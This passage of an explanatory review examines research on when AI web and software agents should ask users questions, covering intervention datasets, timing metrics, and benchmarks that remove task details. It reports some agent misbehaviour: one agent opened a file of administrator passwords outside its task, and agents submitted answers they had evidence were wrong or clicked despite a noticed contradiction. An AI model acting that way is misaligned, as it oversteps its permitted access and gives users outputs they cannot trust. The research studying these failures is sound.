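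Explicit interventions leave a clear record, such as a pause or a new instruction. For implicit ones, the researchers inferred the user's intent from mouse movements and screen recordings. They acknowledge that this method is rough and may have affected which kinds of implicit intervention they found, according to *Here, Let Me Help*, CHI 2026 map's review of the study.

A mouse record could mistake reading for help, and it would miss doubts that a person doesn't act on. A traveller may move the pointer towards the nonstop flight to guide the agent, or because she follows the text with her mouse as she reads the list. Another may notice that the agent is on the wrong page and decide to give it ten more seconds, without touching anything.

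The distinction is still useful for interpreting the hands-off users in CowCorpus, who never took over from the agent. Some of them may have helped it in ways that a record of interventions doesn't include. If so, they were less satisfied with the agent's work than the label suggests.

Kim and colleagues found that interventions depended on how the task was structured and where the agent's execution failed. According to the review, the website's design also had an effect. This is another reason to doubt that users fall into fixed types, since the same person may need to intervene on one airline's site and not on another's. A rule based only on the user's personality would therefore miss much of what causes people to step in.

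### How far the two studies agree

Both studies treat stepping in as a normal part of working with an agent and found that people did it for more than one reason. Their methods differ enough that their intervention rates wouldn't be comparable.

| | CowCorpus | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20, aged 20 to 30 | 30, mostly new to web agents |
| Setting | A browser extension they installed | A laboratory |
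| Tasks | Ten set and ten chosen by each person | 12 set tasks |
| Websites | Varied with the task | Six chosen by the researchers |
| What counts as stepping in | Taking over from the agent | Also guiding it without stopping it |

The CowCorpus participants had somewhat more experience. Of the 19 who rated their familiarity with agents on a seven-point scale, 14 chose 5 or higher and four chose 3 or lower. The laboratory participants were also young and had university connections, so neither study provides much evidence of how a retired person or someone with poor eyesight would supervise an agent.

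Experience could change the results considerably. According to the review of the laboratory study, the researchers expect that practised users may step in earlier and be less patient with delays. Impatience may explain some interventions in CowCorpus, where the agent worked slowly, although it isn't one of the three motives identified there. Slowness was also among the reasons people interrupted Claude Code. If a traveller takes over because she can type her name faster than the agent, her intervention doesn't show that the agent should have asked her anything.

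Kim and colleagues' findings also suggest improving the interface, such as with clearer signs of progress and more structured ways to respond. If a user steps in because the agent appears frozen, a progress message could prevent that intervention, while a clarifying question or approval request would not address it.

### What an intervention or a silence reveals

An intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the agent should have asked, nor does the lack of one necessarily mean that the user approved. Researchers at USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, however, argue that when an expert could have stepped in and didn't, the robot's actions were already good enough.

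*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea. Earlier methods mostly learned from the moments when a person took control and ignored the rest, but MILE also learns from the moments when the person left the robot alone. Its model is based on the fact that people respond to what they expect the robot to do. If a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass of water, most people will stop it before it hits the glass.

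The argument works well for the glass because an expert can see it and predict what will happen. A user can predict much less from a web page. The traveller may not know that "Continue" adds travel insurance, or that the fare is non-refundable, so she has nothing to react to. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people supervising Operator often let it continue past a manipulative design.

Suppose a traveller watches an agent perform 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. She stops half of the wrong ones and also steps in on 5% of the right ones, perhaps because she misunderstood what the agent was doing or wanted to go faster.

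| | She steps in | She stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The action was wrong | 50 | 50 |
| The action was right | 45 | 855 |

Almost half of her interventions (45 of 95) were unnecessary, and 5.5% of the actions she let pass (50 of 905) were wrong. Her silence is therefore evidence that an action was acceptable, since it lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 5.5%, but it is far from proof. If she caught only 13.6% of the wrong actions, as testers did in Anthropic's coding experiment, the chance of an error after silence would be 9.2%, and the agent could learn almost nothing from her silence.

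The numbers in this table can't be taken from recordings, which don't include what would have happened without the intervention. When the traveller replaces a flight, the agent might have been about to correct the choice itself. On a test website they control, researchers could find out by copying the session at that point and letting the agent continue in the copy. The most realistic recordings come from live sites, where this is hardest because prices and seats change and the agent might make a real booking.

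Interviewing people immediately afterwards would be cheaper. Researchers could replay some of the steps where a participant intervened and ask whether the agent's action would have been acceptable, then replay some she let pass and ask whether she had noticed what the agent did. Her answers wouldn't be perfect, because people reconstruct their reasons after the event, but they would help researchers distinguish actions she approved of from those she never saw.

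## Training a model to predict when the user will step in

If an agent could predict that the traveller was about to change Newark to JFK, it could ask about the airport before she had to stop it. Huq, Wang, Guo and colleagues collected CowCorpus and trained models on its recordings to predict when a user would step in. They built the models into a browser extension and asked people to try it.

### The prediction task

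At each step, the model receives the actions taken so far, a screenshot and accessibility tree of the current page, and the action the agent proposes next. It then chooses whether to ask the user or continue. Its choice counts as correct if it matches the recording, so "ask" is right only at steps where the user intervened.

The person's actions need cleaning before a model can use them, because changing an airport may produce a dozen clicks and key presses in the browser's log. According to *CowPilot* (2025), which describes the extension used to record the sessions, GPT-4o turns this log into a short list of actions with a description of each, such as typing "JFK" into the destination field. Any mistake GPT-4o makes could end up in the history that the predictor learns from.

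Huq and colleagues used 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing. People intervened at 37 of the test steps, or about one in seven. The researchers excluded hands-off users, who never intervened. That is reasonable for training but makes the test easier than real use, where an agent would also serve such users.

The researchers also tested whether the person's earlier actions help with the prediction by removing them from Claude 4 Sonnet's input. Its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.3%. Both percentages fit a sample of just 59 steps, in which case the difference would be three steps.

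### The Perfect Timing Score

Accuracy treats a question one step early as just as wrong as a question ten steps early. Huq and colleagues therefore designed the *Perfect Timing Score*, which gives partial credit:

score = σ(I − Σ 0.2d²) / σ(1)

I is 1 if the model asks at the step where the person intervened and 0 if it doesn't. Each earlier false alarm adds a penalty of 0.2d², where d is its distance in steps from the intervention. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.

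Suppose the traveller steps in at step 6. If the model asks at steps 4 and 6, the penalty is 0.2 × 2² = 0.8, so the score is σ(0.2)/σ(1), or about 0.75. The formula gives these results for other patterns:

| Steps at which the model asks | Score by the formula |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.75 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 0.19 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 0.01 |
| 4 only | 0.42 |
| Never | 0.68 |

The last row is a problem because a model that never asks would get a fairly high score. But in the published results, never asking scores 0. Huq and colleagues say this is because the model fails to identify any intervention, so their scoring must differ from the printed formula when a model never asks.

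Giving every missed intervention a zero wouldn't fully explain the published scores either. The trained version of Gemma, an open model from Google, predicted eight of the 37 interventions (21.6%) but scored 0.303. If each intervention counted equally and every miss scored zero, it couldn't have scored more than 0.216. An untrained model that predicted none of the interventions still scored 0.017. Both scores would make sense if a miss scored zero only when the model never asked, and earned partial credit when it asked too early. Averaging over sessions instead of interventions could also explain Gemma's score. Whatever the rule is, a score of 0.303 doesn't mean the model got the timing right 30% of the time.

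The researchers varied the penalty weight (0.2 in the formula) and found that the models' ranking stayed stable. The trained models' scores changed less than the others, which the researchers interpret as a sign of good timing. The scores may also have changed less because the trained models rarely asked. Gemma raised only eight false alarms, so a heavier penalty had little effect on its score.

The score also penalises some questions that would have been useful. If the agent asks about the airport at step 2, the traveller can answer before it searches for flights to Newark. In the recording she didn't step in until step 4, so the early question counts as a false alarm.

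### What training achieved

Huq and colleagues report an improvement of 61.4% to 63.4% in prediction accuracy over untrained models, meaning percentage points of step accuracy. Gemma 27B rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, and LLaVA 8B, a smaller open model, rose from 18.3% to 81.7%.

An agent that never asks scores 85.3%. Trained Gemma gets the same score because it asked at 16 steps and was right at eight, so its correct questions and false alarms cancelled out.

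Both models also started from a very low baseline. Untrained Gemma asked at about 221 of the 251 steps. Untrained LLaVA seems to have often given neither of the two permitted answers. At the 37 steps where the user intervened, it answered "continue" eight times and never predicted an intervention, which leaves 29 steps with neither answer. Much of LLaVA's improvement therefore probably came from learning to answer in the required form.

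The table compares the models on more informative measures. The numbers of questions and correct predictions are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Questions asked | Interventions predicted (of 37) | Step accuracy | Intervention F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Ask at every step | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 74.1% | 0.198 | 0.147 |
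| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 68.1% | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 68.1% | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| LLaVA 8B, trained | 17 | 8 | 81.7% | 0.296 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 27B, trained | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 | 0.303 |

Training clearly made the questions more precise. Half of Gemma's questions came at a step where the person intervened, compared with 18% for GPT-4o and Claude. Asking at random steps would give about 15%, so those two models were barely better than chance. But Gemma's 50% comes from only 16 questions. If they were independent, the true figure could plausibly be between about 25% and 75%.

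Gemma still missed 29 of the 37 interventions. All three general-purpose models asked more often than the trained models, although Huq and colleagues call them "overly conservative". GPT-4o asked 44 times, more often than people intervened, and its main problem was asking at the wrong steps.

Gemma's lead over Claude in timing (0.303 against 0.293) is too small to matter, especially since Claude's score depended heavily on the prompt. The main comparison used a prompt without reasoning or examples, which happened to be Claude's best. Claude's score fell to 0.164 when it was asked to reason before answering, and to 0.149 when it was instead given two worked examples.

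The same choice disadvantaged Gemini. With two examples and reasoning, Gemini predicted 21 interventions and reached an F1 of 0.318, higher than either trained model. But it also asked 95 times and its timing score was only 0.243, so it wasn't better on every measure. Whether specialised training beats larger models therefore depends on the measure and the prompt.

The tests of different inputs also show that accuracy can be misleading. With two examples and no reasoning, Claude's accuracy was 72.9% from screenshots alone and 74.9% from screenshots plus the accessibility tree. Huq and colleagues take this as evidence that combining the inputs helps, but F1 fell from 0.171 to 0.160. These F1 scores are labelled as averages over both kinds of step, yet 0.160 is exactly Claude's F1 for interventions in the full results. The extra input may just have made Claude ask less often.

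The researchers also found that reasoning lowered the timing scores of both Claude and Gemini. They suggest that people intervene quickly and intuitively, and that a model that has to justify a question becomes hesitant. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The result fits the finding of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues that models given more room to reason asked fewer questions.

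The general-purpose models in the comparison all date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. A small trained model might still be useful because the predictor has to run at every step, and a large model would make each step slower and more expensive.

Precision would also fall if the users included people who never step in. Trained Gemma raised a false alarm at 3.7% of the steps where nobody intervened. If another 251 steps came from such users and the rate stayed the same, Gemma would ask about nine more questions, all counted as wrong, and its precision would fall from 50% to about 31%. Some of those users might welcome a question, but CowCorpus can't show this because it records only what users did.

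### Separate models for different users

Huq and colleagues next trained LLaVA further on each group of users who intervened, so that a model trained on collaborative users, for example, could learn their habits. According to the CowCorpus model card, collaborative users step in rarely and modestly, usually late in the task, and then tend to give control back.

The card also reports how each model did on each group, but its labels appear to be the wrong way round. As printed, the model trained on hands-on users is best for every group. If the rows and columns are swapped, the table agrees with the paper, which reports that the matching model did best for every group except takeover users. These are the timing scores with the labels swapped:

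| Tested on | Collaborative model | Hands-on model | Takeover model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative users | 0.187 | 0.130 | 0.058 |
| Hands-on users | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.468 |
| Takeover users | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

On this reading, the results give some support for adapting to the user. The matching model leads by 0.057 for collaborative users and 0.115 for hands-on users. But scores differ much more between groups than between models. Even the worst model for hands-on users scores more than twice as high as the best one for collaborative users. Hands-on users may be easier to predict, perhaps because they intervene more regularly.

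None of the models works for takeover users. Huq and colleagues attribute the matching model's failure to how few interventions it had to learn from. They suggest that people who rarely intervene could benefit from a model trained on people who intervene often. The evidence for this is weak, because even the best score for takeover users is 0.027, which is close to zero.

The agent can't tell which model to use for a new user until it has watched her work, and a user who seldom intervenes gives it little evidence. The agent would have to start with the general model and switch later, or ask the user how closely she wants to be involved.

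### The PlowPilot trial

A model that predicts only some interventions could still make an agent more pleasant to use. To test this, Huq and colleagues added their predictor to CowPilot to make PlowPilot. The underlying agent is the same, but PlowPilot prompts the user only when the predictor predicts that she will intervene, so she no longer has to watch every proposed action.

Sixteen people took part, four of whom had also helped to create CowCorpus. On average, they rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher than earlier participants had rated CowPilot. An earlier version of the paper reported a 26.5% increase based only on the four returning participants, who repeated the original procedure.

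That earlier version reports that people gave PlowPilot an average of 5.25 out of 7 for making the work faster, compared with 4.05 for CowPilot. They also gave PlowPilot 5.75 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions. With four participants, one person changing an answer by one point moves the average by 0.25.

Percentages are a poor way to describe these changes because they depend on how the answers are numbered. A rise from 4.05 to 5.25 is 30%, but if the researchers had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6, the rise would have been from 3.05 to 4.25, or 39%.

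The comparison with earlier ratings is a larger problem. The four returning participants all used CowPilot first and PlowPilot second. By then they had experience working with an agent, and they might have rated CowPilot higher too if they had tried it again. They were also the only four of the original 20 who accepted the invitation, so they may have been unusually keen on web agents. The other 12 people in the larger trial had not rated CowPilot in the original study, so if the baseline is still the original ratings, most of the comparison is between different people.

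Huq and colleagues attribute the improvement solely to predicting interventions, because nothing else in the software changed. But PlowPilot also relieved people of checking every step, and they might have liked that just as much if the prompts had come at random. The researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to three versions of the extension: one with predicted prompts, one with the same number of prompts at random steps, and one with no prompts. If people rated the version with predicted prompts highest, the improvement could be attributed to the timing.

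The survey's six questions covered effort, control, speed and whether the agent followed the user's preferences. These are reasonable measures of satisfaction, but a traveller can be satisfied with a fast agent and later discover that it booked the wrong date, so a trial should also check the bookings. This is particularly important because the general predictor missed nearly four out of five interventions in the test. A user who relies on its prompts and stops watching could miss mistakes that she would have caught with CowPilot.

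### Inferring when to pause

*Toward Interactive Web Agents* (Sun and Kok, 2025) proposes Web2HMM, which treats the need for user input as a hidden state instead of learning directly from recorded interventions. In the AUTO state, the agent is confident enough to act, and in the PAUSE state, it should ask for input. The agent has to infer the state from what happens during the task.

They use a *hidden Markov model* for this, which is a standard statistical tool for tracking a state that changes over time and can't be observed directly. At every step, the model predicts the current state using the probabilities of moving between the two states, then corrects that prediction using the probability of each observation in each state.

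Suppose an agent is booking a hotel and currently puts the probability of PAUSE at 10%. If AUTO changes to PAUSE 10% of the time and PAUSE continues 60% of the time, the probability of PAUSE at the next step, before the agent sees the next page, is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 15%.

The page then shows that the room costs more than it did in the search results. Suppose a price increase like this appears at 70% of PAUSE steps and 10% of AUTO steps. The probability of PAUSE rises from 15% to (0.15 × 0.7) / (0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.1), or about 55%. An agent that pauses above 50% would now ask the user whether the higher price is acceptable.

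If the agent continues instead and the next page is ordinary, the probability falls. Suppose an ordinary page appears at 20% of PAUSE steps and 80% of AUTO steps. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 13%.

This makes the agent's decisions easy to inspect, because a developer can trace a pause back to the price change. But a hidden Markov model summarises the past in its probabilities for the current state, so it can lose track of an unresolved problem unless the developer adds that problem to the states or observations. In this example, the higher price is still there on the ordinary page, and the guest still hasn't agreed to it. The model also needs another component to work out what to ask.

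Sun and Kok report that Web2HMM was more adaptive and user-aware in simulated hotel bookings. The simulation doesn't show whether real guests would want the agent to pause at the same points.

### Would asking help?

On their project page, Huq and colleagues write that their system predicts "high-value decision points". What it learns from the recordings is where people stepped in, and the recordings don't measure how valuable their input was. The two often coincide, but not always:

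| | The traveller would step in | She would not step in |
|---|---|---|
| Asking would help | The agent selects Newark and she needs JFK | "Continue" adds insurance, and she doesn't notice |
| Asking would not help | She takes over because she can type her name faster | The agent scrolls down the list of fares |

An agent that perfectly predicted when the traveller would step in would ask her about the airport, but it would also interrupt her just as she was about to type her name. It would not ask about the insurance, which is what she most needs to be asked about.

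The difference matters most for serious mistakes. In the wedding example, the agent is 70% sure the traveller wants the cheapest fare. The right flight is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −20, and asking subtracts 1. Suppose she can also correct a wrong booking if she notices it in time, which subtracts 2. If q is the chance that she notices, booking without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (8q − 20(1 − q)), which simplifies to 1 + 8.4q. Asking first is worth 9.

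Booking first is worth 9.4 if she always notices a wrong booking, so the agent should go ahead. If she notices only half the time, that value falls to 5.2 and the agent should ask. In this example, it should ask whenever she would notice fewer than about 95% of wrong bookings. She gains more from a question when she is less likely to step in after a mistake. An agent that asks only when it expects her to step in would therefore skip the question in the cases where it helps her most.

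Predictions of interventions could still be useful in the value-of-information calculation. The agent would need a separate estimate of how likely its action is to be wrong, and a predictor could estimate whether the user would catch the mistake. The predictor would have to produce a probability instead of just "ask" or "continue", because a 20% chance of an intervention might justify a question before a payment, but not before the agent opens another page of search results.

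Interventions can also teach an agent what to do, so it doesn't need to ask. In robotics work at USC RASC, a robot uses a few expert interventions to improve its actions. If the traveller changes Newark to JFK on three trips in a row, the agent could start choosing JFK, whereas a model trained only to predict interventions might learn to ask her about the airport every time.

Using the predictor would also change later data. When the agent asks about the airport and the traveller answers, she no longer has a reason to step in, so the new recording contains no intervention at that point. If developers retrained the model on such recordings without counting her answer, they would teach it that the question was unnecessary. She may also watch less closely because she expects the agent to ask, which would make her silence even weaker evidence of approval.

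To learn where questions help, researchers could have the agent ask at randomly chosen steps, then record whether the answer changed its next action and improved the result. Some of these questions would irritate participants, so there would have to be few of them and participants would have to agree to them. But they would also cover steps where the user would never have stepped in, such as the click that added the insurance.

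## Tests that remove information from the task

Recordings of people working with agents seldom show whether a question would have helped, so some researchers create the need for one by removing a detail from the instructions for a task with a known solution. They give the agent a way to ask for the detail, and because they know what they removed, they can check whether the agent asked in the right cases. In one of these tests, agents shop on a simulated website, while the others described below use code, databases, office software or phone apps.

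### One request, four outcomes

Suppose our traveller's complete request is "Buy a black cabin-size suitcase for under $100". The tester shortens it to "Buy a suitcase for under $100" and gives agents both versions.

| | Agent asks | Agent goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened request | It learns the colour and size, then buys the right suitcase | It buys a large blue one (missed deferral) |
| Complete request | It asks which colour, although she said black (needless deferral) | It buys the right suitcase |

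An agent that acts on the shortened request without asking may still buy the right suitcase by luck, so testers usually score whether it asked as well as what it bought.

These tests also compare success rates. Suppose an agent buys the right suitcase 80% of the time when given the complete request. With details removed, it succeeds 30% of the time if it can't ask questions and 60% if it can. Removing the details reduced success by 50 percentage points, and asking recovered 30 of them. The other 20 could come from gaps the agent didn't notice, badly chosen questions or answers it failed to use.

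These tests are valid only if removing a detail from the task creates a need to ask. If every suitcase under $100 happens to be black and cabin-size, an agent that doesn't ask about color or size has done nothing wrong.

### Shopping with missing attributes

Matsnev's web test, WebShop-Clarification, removes details from half of its shopping tasks. It deletes words such as "black" and "leather" and phrases such as "with color: black", leaving the type of product and the price limit. The agent can search, click or choose "request clarification", which doesn't require it to write a question. If details are missing, choosing that action reveals the full original request, and the agent carries on shopping. Dong and colleagues also removed details from WebShop requests, but their agent had to choose a specific question.

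Matsnev's method separates doubt about the request from doubt about the next action. The agent rates how unclear the request is before it chooses an action. A rating of 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent keeps its ratings and explanations in its history so it can refer to them later.

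He compared this with two methods that use a single confidence score, one that discards the score after each step and one that keeps it in the history. Averaged over five language models, the new method reached an F1 of 0.455 for deciding when to ask, compared with 0.177 and 0.212 for the other two, and it scored highest with every model.

But an agent that asked every time would score about 0.67, because half the tasks are incomplete. Only one of the five models beat that. The counts below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy:

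| Model | Asked when details were missing | Asked when the request was complete | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 34 of 41 | 15 of 38 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 0.614 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 24 of 47 | 24 of 47 | 0.505 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 of 47 | 37 of 44 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 38 | 11 of 43 | 0.151 |

GLM-4.7 clearly asked more often when something was missing. Qwen asked equally often whether or not anything was missing, so its F1 came only from asking in about half of all tasks. The last two models asked more often when the request was complete. This may be because a detailed request gives the agent more to be unsure about. For "a shirt under $50", the agent only has to check the price, but if the shirt must also be black and medium, it may find that the listing calls the colour "charcoal". Matsnev doesn't test this explanation.

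The higher F1 also didn't lead to more correct purchases. Average success on WebShop-Clarification was 10.3% with the new method, against 10.0% and 7.9% with the other two. With GPT-5.1, success fell from 24.5% under the simplest method to 13.6%. Matsnev read failed attempts and found that the agent often wrote at length about whether the request was complete, then reasoned little about its action. He also reports a fall in success from 32.1% to 19.2% on REAL, a set of simulated websites where no details were removed from the tasks. Averaged across all models and benchmarks, success fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%.

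The method did better at household chores, where F1 averaged 0.68, compared with 0.39 and 0.50. Always asking would score nearly as well by F1, but it would be the right decision in only about half the tasks, while models using this method were right in 68% on average. Missing information was also easier to notice in the chores. A shortened chore might read "put a mug somewhere", which makes it fairly clear that something is missing, whereas people really do ask for "a shirt under $50".

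### Gaps that appear during coding work

In WebShop-Clarification, the agent could in principle find the gap by reading the request. HiL-Bench, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks in which many gaps appear only as the agent works. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but "quick" is not defined.

Each task has three to five gaps, which may be missing values, ambiguous requirements or contradictions. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. The researchers kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model could solve it about 90% of the time when given the information to fill every gap.

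One test checked whether agents had to explore to find the gaps in a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had only the written task and the means to ask, and 63% when it could also inspect the database. Similarly, a web agent may learn that there is a choice between airports only after the airline's site lists them.

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

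| Model | Database tasks: full information | Had to ask | Gaps found | Software tasks: full information | Had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |

Across both kinds of task, success fell from 75–89% to 4–24%. Part of this drop comes from requiring agents to close every gap. Suppose an agent has an independent 62% chance of finding each of four gaps. It would find all four in about 15% of single attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 38% of the time. Claude therefore noticed gaps much more often than its success rate suggests. The share of gaps found is a better measure of noticing, but it was still below 40% for every model on the software tasks.

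A language model judges the agents' questions and rejects any that are too broad. If a question covers two pieces of missing information, the model gives only the one the question targets more directly. In a check against human labels, the model accepted 91% of the questions that people considered relevant, so agents lost some credit for reasonable questions.

Agents didn't always ask about the problems they noticed. Claude sometimes submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Among the database failures that the researchers attributed to pursuing the wrong goal, this happened in 9 of 20 cases when Claude couldn't ask and in 8 of 20 when it could.

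The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to train Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. A question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap, so the model can ask several bad questions for each good one and still gain reward.

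Elfeki and colleagues report that training improved precision, recall and task success on 30 held-out tasks of each kind. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. They conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve itself. It may also have learned that tasks in this benchmark always have several gaps, and that the judge prefers narrow questions. Testing the trained model on tasks with no missing information would help distinguish these explanations.

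This reward also treats every missing detail alike, which is reasonable when each one blocks the task. For a shopping agent, a reward based on the value of information would be better, because some missing details hardly affect the purchase.

### Checking whether a missing detail matters

*LHAW* describes a way to find out which missing details matter. A language model divides an instruction into pieces and estimates how much harm removing each one would do and how easily an agent could guess it. It then removes one or two pieces, and agents attempt the shortened task several times:

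- If they always fail, the gap is *outcome-critical*.
- If they sometimes succeed and the results vary, it is *divergent*.
- If they always succeed, it is *benign*.

The researchers discard a shortened task if it has become a different but valid one. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "Find all users", which an agent can do correctly without asking anything.

Trials are better evidence than a model's guess about whether an agent needs the missing information, but a few failures don't prove that it does. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time without that information will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had three attempts at each coding task labelled outcome-critical, it solved 45% of the tasks at least once without asking.

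The final set has 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks, none of them purely about the web. The results on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, show how much asking can recover:

| Model | Complete task | Shortened, could not ask | Shortened, could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
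| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The scores on complete tasks are near-perfect partly because the researchers kept only tasks that their reference models could solve. Still, no model in the table got back to its original score, even though the simulated user would supply any missing information the agent asked about.

On TheAgentCompany, the simulated workplace that includes web pages, asking helped much less. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 31.8% to 38.9%. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts and improved by only 6.5 points. As in the timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues, the tasks may have been too hard for an answer to help much.

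### Missing goals and missing rules

An agent with an unclear goal may get stuck, but an agent that hasn't been told a rule can carry on and break it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, compared these cases on 48 command-line and tool tasks. They wrote six incomplete versions of each task, making the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models with each of four harnesses three times, for 20,160 runs in total.

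| Version | Completed | Completed within the rules | Agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when the rules were missing. This suggests that they ask mainly when they can't continue the task. A web agent that was not told "don't share my phone number" can still fill in the form and finish the booking, so nothing prompts it to ask.

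The test behind the zero in the last row is stricter than it looks, because it applies the removed rules even though the agent never saw them. Some violations were still avoidable. In one case, the agent opened a file of administrator passwords while creating a storage folder, which it should have hesitated to do even without being told. Other rules could be impossible to guess, so restricting what the agent can open may protect users better than expecting it to ask.

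The harness also had a large effect on how often agents asked. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of the incomplete runs with the NullClaw harness and 3.0% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often with NullClaw (10.5%) than with OpenClaw (19.4%). Elfeki and colleagues tested every model in the same harness, so the asking patterns they attribute to the models themselves might be quite different in another.

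Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. Huang and colleagues estimate how often agents would have succeeded with answers. For each run in which the agent asked, they substitute the average result for the same task, model and harness with complete instructions. If an agent asks in 30 of 100 runs, fails all 30, and normally succeeds 80% of the time with complete instructions, the estimate adds 24 percentage points to its success rate. The estimated success rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but reaches only 3.2% when rules are missing, because few agents asked.

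### When the right response is to stop

Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, built a dataset called ConflictGUI to test whether agents notice mistakes that make an instruction impossible to follow. It pairs normal instructions for phone apps with altered ones. An altered instruction may contradict itself, for example by telling the agent to press "delete" to save a file, or conflict with the screen, for example by asking for a red button when all the buttons are blue. The agent sees one screenshot and must choose a single action, and the only correct action for an impossible instruction is to stop.

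Most agents chose the right action on over 70% of the normal instructions but stopped for fewer than 10% of the impossible ones. Sometimes an agent mentioned the contradiction in its reasoning and then clicked anyway.

The researchers' remedy, ConflictGuard, begins with a prompt telling the agent to check whether the instruction is feasible. It also uses *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal numerical state while it runs. By comparing these states for matched normal and impossible instructions, the researchers found patterns associated with a conflict. When such a pattern appears, the software adjusts the model's state to make stopping more likely. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B:

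| | Correct on normal instructions | Stopped for self-contradictions | Stopped for conflicts with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Prompt only | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Prompt and steering | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

Steering requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a closed model through an API can't do it. The researchers also identified the patterns from conflicts that language models had written for the same dataset, and users' own mistakes may look different.

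Stopping is the right choice here only because the agent can't ask. A traveller who tells an agent to press the red "Book" button when the button is blue has probably misremembered the colour, and asking her would be better than ending the task. If she asks it to cancel her flight to keep her seat, the agent should not cancel, but it still needs to find out what she meant.

### How the test design affects the results

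*Deleted details can leave traces.* In one *LHAW* example, the original instruction tells the agent to make sure that values in a spreadsheet are horizontally centred in their cells. The shortened version says "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is odd enough that an agent may notice something is missing. Real users more often write something that sounds complete, such as "format it nicely".

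Vague wording seems to be harder for agents than missing details. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of office tasks when the researchers deleted details, but 19.2% when they replaced those details with vague phrases. They suggest that agents are more likely to recognise a gap and ask when a detail is deleted, while a vague phrase leads them to make a confident wrong assumption. The comparison only partly supports this explanation because it measured success, not how often the agent asked. Still, the main benchmark used only deletion, which may have made its gaps easier to notice than those in ordinary requests.

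*The share of incomplete tasks affects precision.* Matsnev removed details from half of his tasks. GLM-4.7 asked in 83% of the incomplete shopping tasks and 39% of the complete ones, so 69% of the tasks in which it asked were incomplete. If only one in ten real requests were incomplete and the model asked at the same rates, that figure would fall to 19%. Real shoppers probably leave out important details much more often for some products than for others.

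*A warning in the prompt makes agents ask more.* *LHAW* tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 attempts at shortened tasks. It added different notes about the user to the prompt and measured how much more partial progress the agent made when it could ask.

| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
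| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy but available, ask if necessary information is missing | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer, do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

The same model asked more than twice as many questions with the last note as with the first. Compared with no note, the last note led to 80 more questions but a gain of only 2.3 points, so most of the extra questions probably achieved little.

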